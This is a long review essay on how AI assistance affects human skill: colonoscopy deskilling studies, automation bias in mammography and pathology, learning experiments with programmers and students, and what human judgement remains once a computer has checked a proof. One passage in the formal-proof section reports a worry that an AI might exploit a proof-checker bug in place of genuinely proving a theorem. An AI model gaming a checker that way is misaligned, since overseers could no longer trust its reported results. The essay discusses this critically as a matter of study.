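Part of the answer may be what the researchers counted. In Poland and Japan they counted adenomas of any size, while in Norway they counted only polyps that the doctor judged by eye to be at least 5 mm. AI helps most with small growths. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial of 685 patients in which the extra adenomas found with AI were mostly under 10 mm, and many were 5 mm or less. A doctor who has come to depend on AI would probably miss more of these small adenomas without it, and the Norwegian measure leaves out the smallest. The Polish figures fit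 this idea. Doctors found advanced adenomas, those most likely to become cancer, as often after AI was introduced as before, at about six per 100 colonoscopies. But advanced adenomas are rare enough that a real change could have gone unnoticed.

If the missed growths were mostly tiny, the fall in detection matters less to patients than its size suggests. Henry and East (2026) argue in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that a higher detection rate can even go with finding fewer cancers. In the Japanese data, doctors found more adenomas with AI but fewer invasive cancers, 16 compared with 31 without it. They suggest that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answers that the numbers are small and that these cancers averaged about 2 cm across, too large for AI to make much difference to finding them.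 The team thinks the patients in the two groups probably differed in some way that the matching didn't account for.

Timing could matter too. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A loss that fades after doctors stop using AI would appear in Poland but not in Norway. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Japanese doctors also moved between rooms with and without AI and did not decline.

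All three studies compare different patients at different times. In Poland, the screening programme stopped halfway through the study, and a change in patients could have made it look as if doctors had lost skill. In Norway, more of the patients in the last phase had symptoms, and the less experienced doctors had an average of about 17 months between their first and final procedures, which gave them time to improve for other reasons. Doctors in Japan had even longer, three years, so practice could have hidden a loss of skill.

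The remaining explanation for the difference is chance. Thousands of patients took part, but the question is whether doctors change, and there were only 19 doctors in Poland and 13 in Norway. The confidence intervals for the experienced doctors in the two countries overlap between odds ratios of 0.76 and 0.89. For a doctor who starts at 28%, a fall of two to five percentage points, to between 23% and 26%, would therefore fit both results, although this comparison is loose because the measures differ. A rough test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the two results may be consistent.

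### Lost skill or less effort?

Suppose a doctor finds fewer adenomas on a day when the AI is off. The doctor may have become worse at recognising them, or may be searching less carefully. The difference matters because a doctor who has lost the skill needs to practise, while one who is searching carelessly may need only a reminder or an audit.

The Polish results look more like lower effort than lost skill, if they are an effect of AI at all. The doctors had almost 28 years of experience on average, and it would be surprising if they forgot within three months what an adenoma looks like. In the second period they also did 648 colonoscopies without AI, about four fifths as many as in the first, plus 734 with AI. The usual worry is that AI makes people lose skills by taking away their practice, but these doctors lost very little practice.

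Eye-tracking offers some evidence that AI changes how doctors search. Budzyń and colleagues and Pedersen and colleagues both cite a 2022 experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was helping. Two Israeli doctors, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, take this to mean that doctors wait for the AI's marks instead of searching systematically. But this was with the AI switched on, and nobody has shown that doctors keep the habit when it is off.

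van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish paper, offer a kinder interpretation, which they call *skill reallocation*. When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and attend to other things. A doctor who trusts the AI to spot polyps might spend more effort on exposing the whole lining or on deciding which growths matter. They see no harm in this as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong, for instance through regular sessions with it switched off. It is a reasonable idea, but Budzyń and colleagues did not measure whether the Polish doctors got better at anything else.

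Skill and effort can't be separated perfectly, because knowing where to look is part of the skill. A doctor who has spent a year waiting for the AI's boxes may try hard on a day without them and still scan the screen badly. But researchers could separate the two much better than they have by showing doctors the same recorded colonoscopies before and after a year of using AI, and rewarding them for finding every polyp. Using the same recordings would remove any difference between patients. Doctors who still missed more than before would have lost skill, and the time they needed to recover would show how severe the loss was. The Polish researchers did not even have data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the tube, which is the simplest available sign of effort.

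The Norwegian study comes closest to testing for a lasting loss, since its last phase began after the AI was removed. On average, the experienced doctors did their final procedures about four months after their procedures with AI. If they had searched less well for the first few weeks and then recovered, the average for the whole phase could easily have hidden the decline.

### Giving up a correct judgement

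Doctors can also do worse while using AI because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Researchers have better evidence for this than for deskilling, because they can control what suggestions the AI gives the doctor.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues, in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten mammogram readers from Britain's national screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers read a set of cases without AI and then again with it six weeks later. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 of the 60 cases in the final analysis. In those 14, the typical reader detected 71% of the cancers without AI and 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that the readers' eyes also settled on these images slightly less often, and for slightly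 less time, when they had AI.

The AI's false alarms did not mislead readers in the same way. In the 14 cases where the AI had marked something harmless, readers correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without it. They seem to have examined the AI's marks critically and paid less attention to places with no mark. The AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, so the experiment can't show how often this would happen in a clinic. Readers also always worked without AI first, and that order could have affected the results.

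In an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, radiologists read an image, saw deliberately wrong AI advice, and could then revise their answer. In 61 of 180 cases, about a third, they moved from a correct reading towards the wrong advice. Showing them which parts of the image had influenced the AI roughly halved these errors. Even with this information, the most experienced radiologists made a biased decision in about one in six of the manipulated cases.

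In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. The researchers classed each estimate as above or below 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, the expert moved from one side of 25% to the other, agreeing with the AI. The change corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one 38 times, or in about 7% of all assessments. This percentage is not comparable with the radiologists' 34%, because the 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right or agreed with the expert from the start. Under time pressure, the experts did not give up correct judgements more often, but when they did, their errors were larger.

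Experience protects people in some of these experiments and not in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, the inexperienced readers gave a clean result in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. The very experienced readers gave a clean result in 19 of 30 both times. But in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, an earlier experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, Sánchez reports. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared these results with the readers' performance without AI. Some of the gap may therefore exist because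 the AI's wrong suggestions were on harder images.

Automation bias is different from deskilling because the person still has the skill. The mammogram readers had found most of those 14 cancers six weeks earlier, and would presumably have found them again without the AI. Testing doctors without the AI would reveal deskilling but miss automation bias, while testing them with it could hide deskilling for as long as the AI is right. The two could also make each other worse, since people who trust their own judgment less have less reason to disagree with the AI. None of these experiments followed readers for long enough to test this.

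Doctors who use AI can still do better overall, as they did in a large Swedish mammography trial. An AI that is usually right will correct more mistakes than it causes. But a person whose job is to catch the AI's errors is useful only when the AI is wrong, and these doctors did worst in those cases.

### From polyps to papers

Colonoscopy is a good place to look for deskilling because a doctor does the same task hundreds of times and a laboratory can confirm what each growth was. Even so, three research groups with thousands of patients could not settle whether detection falls by a few percentage points. Nobody keeps comparable records for people who judge research. Journal editors do not know how many flawed papers each referee has let through, so referees could decline as much as the Polish doctors seemed to without anybody noticing.

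A growth may be visible for less than a second, so lapses of attention probably do more harm in colonoscopy than among referees, who can take their time. But the Polish doctors kept doing unassisted procedures throughout, whereas a scientist who hands all data analysis to an AI may not do any for years. None of the three studies tested what happens to an expert who stops completely.

The findings on wrong advice probably apply more directly. A referee who starts from an AI's report that a paper has no errors is much like a radiologist looking at a mammogram with no marks on it. Reading the paper before the report would be sensible, although radiologists who formed their own view first still gave it up in a third of cases.

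Detection is also a narrow kind of judgement. Whether a growth is an adenoma has a definite answer, but judging whether an experiment supports its conclusion often requires weighing several explanations at once. That is closer to diagnosing a patient from a complicated history. Sánchez found only one randomised trial of how AI affects doctors' performance at this kind of diagnosis, and it did not test whether they got worse once the AI was gone.

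The Polish doctors had also learned to find adenomas long before they had AI to help them. Whatever happened to that skill in those three months, a doctor who trains with the AI's boxes on the screen from the first day may never develop it.

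## Do people who learn with AI become able to find its mistakes?

A beginner has no skill to lose, so comparing people before and after they start using AI cannot reveal never-skilling. Researchers have to have two similar groups learn the same thing, one with AI and one without, and then test both without it. They have done this with programmers and school students, usually over about an hour. The programmers' results bear most directly on judging AI research, because part of their test was finding faults in code.

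### Learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for the programming language Python. Trio helps a program do several things at once, such as fetching one file while it waits for another. All the programmers had used Python for more than a year, but none had used Trio. A randomly chosen half could use an AI chat assistant that saw their code and would write a complete, correct solution if they asked. Both groups got written instructions and could search the web.

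Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran, and then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Afterwards they took a 14-question quiz without AI. Some questions were about finding the fault in a piece of code, some about what a piece of code did, and some about the ideas behind Trio. Participants didn't have to write code in the quiz, since programmers can easily look up the syntax.

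The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those who had worked without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, which employs Tamkin. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17.) The two averages were about three quarters of a standard deviation apart (Cohen's *d* = 0.738, p = 0.010). If scores follow a bell curve, about 77% of the people who worked without AI would beat the average AI user.

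People using AI finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.391). Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But all the AI users finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

The gap was widest on the debugging questions, where it matters most if people are going to supervise AI. Shen and Tamkin think it was widest there because AI users ran into fewer errors. The typical programmer without AI ran into three, and the typical AI user ran into one. Some of these errors were mistyped names, but others taught people something about Trio. For example, Python gives a warning if a program sets up a job and never waits for it to run. A programmer who sees this warning has to work out how Trio runs its jobs, which the quiz tested. The explanation is plausible, but Shen and Tamkin had not planned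 to compare types of question, so the evidence for the debugging gap is weaker than the evidence for the overall gap.

Anthropic describes the participants as "mostly junior", yet more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, though some of these subgroups were very small. This fits Greengrass's suggestion that never-skilling can affect experienced people too.

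The quiz came minutes after the tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the gap would have lasted. A programmer who needed Trio for work would use it again the next day and might soon catch up. The participants were also paid a flat fee and told to work as fast as possible, so they had little reason to study the library for its own sake.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

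| How people used the AI | Number of people | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
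| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The 12 people who relied on AI to write or repair their code averaged about 33%. The 12 who used it to understand what they were doing averaged about 69%, almost the same as the programmers who had no AI. So even the people who used AI to understand their work did not clearly learn more than they would have without it.

Anthropic acknowledges that this comparison does not establish that asking for explanations protects learning. The researchers decided at random who could use the AI, but not how people used it. Those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers to begin with, or more curious, and might have scored well anyway. Confusion may also have led people to rely on the AI, since someone who is already lost has more reason to keep asking it to fix their code. An experiment could establish cause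 by randomly giving some people an assistant that explains but refuses to write code.

Not every kind of effort seemed to help. Some participants retyped the AI's code instead of pasting it, which took longer, but they scored no better on the quiz.

Coding agents write and change whole programs with little direction, so their users do less than chatbot users, who must at least put a question into words. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compares the two kinds of tool in a study that recruited 59 computing students, 11 of them doctoral students. In the first task, students with an agent sent about six prompts on average, compared with about twelve for students with a chatbot. The agent users were productive but understood their code less well, which made it harder for them to extend the code in a second task. Using agents also hid differences in the students' underlying skill, so a supervisor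 who sees only the finished program may be unable to tell which students understand it.

### Copying wrong answers in mathematics

The programmers' assistant could supply correct code, but students in a Turkish high school had a much less reliable one, so their case is a better test of whether learners notice an AI's mistakes. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment with nearly 1,000 of these students in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without notes or laptops. Every exam problem resembled one of the practice problems.

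The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice period. Some classes had only their books and notes. Others had an open chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, that would give the answer if a student asked. The rest had a guided tutor built on the same model. Teachers had given it the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, and its instructions were to offer hints without revealing the solution. The figure below for each tool is the average score of the students without AI plus the tool's estimated effect.

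| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Open chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Guided tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The open chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, relative to students who had books and notes but no AI. The guided tutor more than doubled practice scores and made no detectable difference to exam scores. It seems to have prevented the harm, but it did not help students learn more than they would have without AI.

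Bastani and colleagues asked the open chatbot each of the 57 practice problems ten times, and it answered correctly only 51% of the time. Students with the chatbot did worse in practice on the problems it tended to get wrong, so many of them evidently accepted its mistakes. The chatbot's arithmetic errors lowered their practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did. High-school students should be able to catch arithmetic errors, so they were most likely copying without following the steps.

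The chatbot seems to have hurt students' learning by letting them skip the practice, and a more accurate chatbot would let them skip it too. If mis-skilling were the cause, students should have done especially badly on exam problems that matched the ones where the chatbot's reasoning was wrong, but the researchers found no evidence that they did.

The students with the open chatbot did not think they had learned less than the others, and those with the guided tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. A doctoral student who feels that AI is speeding up their training could easily be wrong in the same way.

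Each exam came right after practice, so these results also don't show how long the harm lasts. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes a field experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students that included a test one week later. Students with AI support progressed more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but they got a larger share of those right. AI help is not always a shortcut, and learners' speed through exercises is a poor guide to how well they are doing.

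### Giving up sooner

People who practise with AI may also stop trying when it is gone. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults recruited online. Participants solved fraction problems in two experiments and answered questions about short texts in the third. The AI group had a chatbot in a sidebar for most of the session, until it disappeared without warning. Everyone then answered three final questions alone. They could skip any question, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

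| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: no AI | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. To exclude people who could not do basic fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. But people in the AI group could pass this test by copying the chatbot's answers. As a result, the exclusions, including those for inattention, removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, which left more weak participants in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took before the AI appeared. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to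 6. It was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping no longer was.

Skipping a question reflects effort as much as ability. In all three experiments, the extra questions that the AI group skipped amount to about half of the gap in questions solved. These adults had practised less than the others, and some had apparently lost patience with working unaided, but they had not forgotten how to subtract fractions in a quarter of an hour. It was also unclear whether the Polish doctors had lost skill or were making less effort. Either could have much the same effect on a referee's work, because nobody forces a referee to rework a doubtful calculation.

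Liu and colleagues also asked people in the second experiment how they had used the chatbot. The 61% who mainly wanted answers solved 65% of the final problems, and the 27% who wanted hints or clarifications solved 76%. The remaining 12%, who said they had not used the chatbot, solved 89%, while people who were never offered AI solved only 77%. Both of these groups worked alone, so the chatbot cannot explain the difference between them. The non-users were probably more able or more determined from the start, even though the easy test at the beginning had shown no significant difference between the groups. The people who asked for hints may have been unusual too, so their higher score may not show that hints are harmless and answers are not. The same may be true of the programmers who asked about concepts.

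The Turkish study left open whether accurate answers alone are enough to protect learners, because its guided tutor gave hints and also had the right answers, unlike the open chatbot. The experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that they are not enough, since people still did worse afterwards even though the chatbot had the correct solutions.

### Support workers who kept what they learned

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of customer support, suggests the opposite. It followed 5,172 people who answered technical questions by chat for a business software company. During each conversation, an AI tool showed the worker suggested replies and links to the company's technical documents. Only the worker saw these suggestions, and could send, edit or ignore them. The tool's developers had trained it on past conversations, giving extra weight to those of the best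 workers.

Workers with the tool resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the newest and least skilled improved the most. People with the tool did as well after two months in the job as people without it did after more than six months.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether workers had learned anything from the tool by looking at outages, when a technical fault stopped its suggestions for anywhere from a few minutes to a few hours. During outages, workers who had been using the tool finished their chats about 15% to 25% faster than they had before they got it. The improvement was small during outages in the first month and larger during outages after three months, as we would expect if people were gradually picking up better ways of working.

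The evidence for learning is much weaker than the evidence for the 15% gain. The researchers had no record of whether each customer's problem was solved, so they could measure only how long chats lasted during an outage. Outages were rare, which makes the estimates imprecise, and the customers who wrote in during them may have had easier problems. When the tool was working, chats were only about 10% to 15% shorter than before workers had it. Chats were even shorter during outages, when workers had no AI help, which gives some reason to suspect that the problems were easier.

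The study found that workers who had followed the AI's suggestions closely from the start became faster during outages, while those who had often ignored them did not. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, takes the study to suggest that inexperienced employees in particular retained what they had learned. That may be true, but the analysis of outages divides workers by how closely they had followed the suggestions, not by experience.

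This counts against the idea that copying an AI prevents learning, since the people who copied most appear to have learned most. But they may have been keener to improve. They were also still doing much of the work themselves, which gave them plenty of unaided practice. On ordinary days the tool made no suggestions in 30% to 40% of chats, and workers adopted on average only 38% of the suggestions they received.

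Nobody tested whether the workers could recognise a bad suggestion. The most skilled workers followed the AI's suggestions more often as the months passed, even though having the tool slightly reduced both the share of problems they resolved and their customers' satisfaction.

### Programmers over months and years

Studies of working programmers last longer than these experiments but measure different things. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues, 2026) analysed two years of activity logs from 800 developers. Those who used AI wrote substantially more code and deleted significantly more. They may have deleted more because they were catching the AI's mistakes, or only because they were generating more code they didn't need. The logs can't show whether they became better at catching mistakes over the two years.

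*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) tracks how professional engineers see their own work over time. Their attention shifted modestly towards verification during the study. If that continues, programmers will spend more time on the kind of task where Shen and Tamkin found the widest gap.

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. They said they were more productive but worried about losing their skills, according to Shibu (2025), in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a summary of the findings, reports that they used Claude in 60% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier. It also describes a "supervision paradox", which is the same problem Bainbridge identified.

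These are worries, and nobody tested whether the staff had become worse at reviewing code. People misjudge their own skills in both directions. The Turkish students failed to notice that they had learned less, and a programmer who feels rusty after months of using AI might recover within a week. Most of the Anthropic staff presumably learned to program before AI could do much of it for them, like the first generation of operators in Bainbridge's automated plants, so their experience is better evidence about deskilling than about people who have always worked with AI.

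### Why AI help harms some learners and not others

One explanation is that people learn the reasoning they do themselves. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues argue in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) that people develop skill by attempting, failing and revising, and that a tool that does these things for them may stop the skill from forming. On this view, nobody learns to prove theorems by reading finished proofs. The programmers' errors and the results of the Turkish students who asked for answers both fit this theory well.

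The support workers fit it less well, because following suggestions seems to have helped them. The difference may lie in what they were copying. A worker who sends a confused customer a good suggested question sees the whole question and practises asking it. The answer to a mathematics problem leaves out most of what the student needs to learn, and much of what AI gives a research trainee is closer to that. A student who asks for a data analysis receives a chart and an estimate, and may never see the other statistical models that would have given a different result.

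Feedback may also affect whether people learn. Tsipursky suggests that support workers learned because they saw how customers reacted and could apply the lesson to the next case. No study has tested this by varying only the feedback. If this is right, much of science is at a disadvantage because its feedback is slow. A programmer often sees an error within seconds, and a support worker hears from the customer within minutes, but a student who chooses the wrong statistical model may hear about it from a referee a year later, or never.

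How researchers test people also affects what they find. Both AI tools in the Turkish school would have looked like a great success if only practice scores had been measured. The support workers faced something like an unaided test, but it measured their speed, and Shen and Tamkin would have found no harm if they had measured only speed.

Even a good unaided test does not fully show whether people can find an AI's mistakes. Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions come closest, but they covered short pieces of code and were asked soon after a lesson on the same library. A more direct test would give trainees a convincing AI-written analysis with a known flaw and let them use their usual tools. It would then compare how many found the flaw among those who had trained with AI and among those who had done such analyses by hand.

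None of these studies followed research trainees for years, and Shen and Tamkin call for studies that last months or years. The harm could grow if each skipped exercise makes the next one harder. It could also fade, because a doctoral student has many chances to learn the same lesson. A student who lets an AI clean the data for one project will probably face another messy dataset within the year, and can learn from it if they don't hand that one to an AI too.

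## What is left to judge when a computer has checked a mathematical proof?

Feedback is slow in much of science, but in mathematics a computer can check every step of a formal proof, however long. This makes mathematics a good place to see what people still have to judge once a machine has checked that a proof is correct.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on one line, apart from some that mathematicians already understood. According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, the hypothesis matters because it gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray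 from its expected value.

Alpöge posted the 17 million lines of code with a four-page note instead of a paper. The code is in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The note gave the length of a written version as more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later called this figure a joke, and that the real length is 60,000 pages.

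### What the Lean community checked

Confirmation came a day later in Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two organisations endorsed this joint statement: the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The statement reports four checks:

1. *The formal statement is right.* Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it carefully.
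2. *The code compiles.* Dozens of people ran Alpöge's code without errors and got the same file of elementary proof steps.
3. *The code proves that statement and no other.* Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
4. *The proof is valid.* Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. They worked on an inert copy, so malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere.

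Only the first check takes mathematical judgement, and people had done most of that work before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a project that built up the theory of the zeta function in Mathlib and formally stated the hypothesis. Computers did nearly all the work in the other three checks. The community could therefore vouch for 17 million lines within a day, although, as *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) points out, no human has read them.

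### How a proof checker works

A proof checker starts from *axioms*, which are statements it accepts without proof, and *inference rules*, which determine what follows from what. One such rule is that Q follows from "P" and "if P then Q". Everything else comes from definitions. Lean, for example, builds the whole numbers from zero and the idea of the next number. Two rules then define addition: adding 0 to a number leaves it unchanged, and adding the number after *b* to *a* gives the number after *a* + *b*.

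These rules are enough to prove that 2 + 2 = 4. Since 2 is the number after 1, 2 + 2 is the number after 2 + 1. Similarly, 2 + 1 is the number after 2 + 0, and 2 + 0 is 2. So 2 + 1 is 3, and 2 + 2 is 4. A computer can check each step by comparing it with the rules, which requires no understanding of what a number is.

A formal proof of a difficult theorem works in the same way, with far more steps. A person or an AI writes instructions, which Lean expands into elementary steps. A small program called the *kernel* then checks every step and rejects the proof if any step breaks a rule. Only the kernel has to be right, so it doesn't matter whether a great mathematician or an unreliable AI wrote the instructions.

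Until recently, few mathematicians wrote formal proofs because doing so took so much labour. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

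The kernel can have bugs too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that people worried an AI might exploit one instead of proving what it was asked to prove. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try this in Lean unless someone told it to. The usual protection is to run several independent checkers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also built a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. That guarantee relies on set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Con-leche was one of the programs that accepted the Riemann proof.

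Once a computer has checked a proof, there is very little doubt that its steps are right, but there can be much more doubt about what they prove.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A number is *perfect* if it equals the sum of its divisors other than itself. The divisors of 6 are 1, 2, 3 and 6, and 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, so 6 is perfect. Mathematicians have wondered for centuries whether a perfect number can be odd.

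Suppose an AI sets out to prove that no odd number is perfect, but its formal definition of "perfect" mistakenly includes the number itself among the divisors to be added. The divisors of 6 now add up to 12, so 6 no longer counts as perfect. Nor does any other number above 1, because the sum includes both the number and 1 and is therefore too big. The theorem "no odd number greater than 1 is perfect" now has a two-line proof. A proof checker will correctly accept it, because every step follows from the definition. But the proof establishes only the obvious fact that an odd number greater than 1 is smaller than the sum of all its divisors.

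Somebody who knows what "perfect" should mean can catch this by reading the definition. They could also test it on a familiar case, since a definition that excludes 6 must be wrong.

A slip can also make a statement false. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3 and *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers. The obvious way to write this in Lean uses a type of number that includes zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of it would pass the checker, so anyone trying to prove it would eventually discover the slip. But an AI trying to *disprove* it would succeed at once, and a careless reader might think that Fermat had been wrong.

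Real cases are harder to spot. González (2025), in *MENTA v6*, told a Lean forum in May that he had formalised a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and that the proof contained no "sorry", the word that marks a gap in a Lean proof. The first reply quoted a comment in the code that called its zeta function a "stub", which normally means a placeholder. Proving a theorem about a placeholder establishes nothing about the prime numbers. Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, warns of another trick, adding axioms. Someone who added the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom could prove it in one line.

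In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. A few days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month after that, Buzzard counted about 38 results, out of 290 with Lean code, in which the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always did. In one paper, about a question in algebra open since 1960, the main theorem in the code was a corollary of the paper's result. A reader who knew only that the paper "came with a Lean proof" would have wrongly believed that Lean had checked the result itself.

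The Riemann hypothesis was easy to state formally because its definitions were already in Mathlib. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, needs more than 10,000 lines of new code. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

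This is good evidence that no definition left out a group that belongs on the list, because that group would be a counterexample and the theorem would be impossible to prove. But if a definition let in extra groups, the theorem would be weaker and easier to prove, as with the perfect numbers. Only a reader who knows the groups is likely to notice that mistake.

Formal proof therefore saves a great deal of human judgement when people have already agreed on the definitions, and much less when an AI has written them. A mistake in a definition could also spread to later theorems that build on it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, seven experts in formalisation, welcome the idea of a vast formal library but warn that it will probably do lasting damage if people build it badly.

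### Generating, verifying and digesting

Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, thinks mathematicians have always wanted more from a proof than correctness. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) starts with the goal of solving as many problems as possible, then adds what that goal leaves out. The solutions must be correct, so someone has to verify them. Other mathematicians must be able to follow them, accept them and use them in their own work. The best results should also reach the textbooks, in a form that students can learn. Tao calls everything after verification *digestion*, so the three main parts of the work are generating, verifying and digesting proofs.

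AI has sped up the first two much more than the third. Tao expects proofs to go from scarce to abundant, with a growing pile of correct results that nobody has had time to absorb. There are early signs of this on a website that collects problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It holds dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has volunteered to check and vouch for. Some submitters say they aren't qualified to check the proofs themselves.

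Tao gives several reasons why AI proofs are hard to read. They are often long on trivial points and brief on the most interesting ones. They also tend to lack an overview that would help a reader decide whether to continue, and to include little about how the result relates to earlier work. People who write up their own proofs can describe their false starts and what finally worked, but AI systems reveal little about how they reached an answer.

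The last reason is that a proof can be too well written. When mathematicians find a step difficult, their writing usually shows it, for example through an apology or an unusually careful intermediate result. Readers can use these signs to see where to slow down, and Tao considers them one of the main ways in which people in a field pass on tacit knowledge. An AI that makes every step look equally easy removes these signs. As a young man, Tao covered a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, who was known for difficult papers, in frustrated notes. He learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers.

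Some evidence suggests that AI proofs differ from human proofs in more than poor editing. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) describes an experiment with Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek geometry textbook, in which each proof cites earlier results. The citations in AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to those in human proofs. The pattern held across different models and prompts, and AI departed from the human route more often when the proof was more complex. However, elementary geometry is very different from current research, and an unfamiliar route is not necessarily harder to follow.

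Tao suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would call a proof that no human can explain "incomplete", even after a computer has verified it. By this standard, the Riemann proof is correct but incomplete. On 25 November, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that it still had no complete human explanation. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is nearly as long, but Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that the AI followed a 1995 account of a proof that mathematicians already understood.

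### Ten questions that were hard to mark

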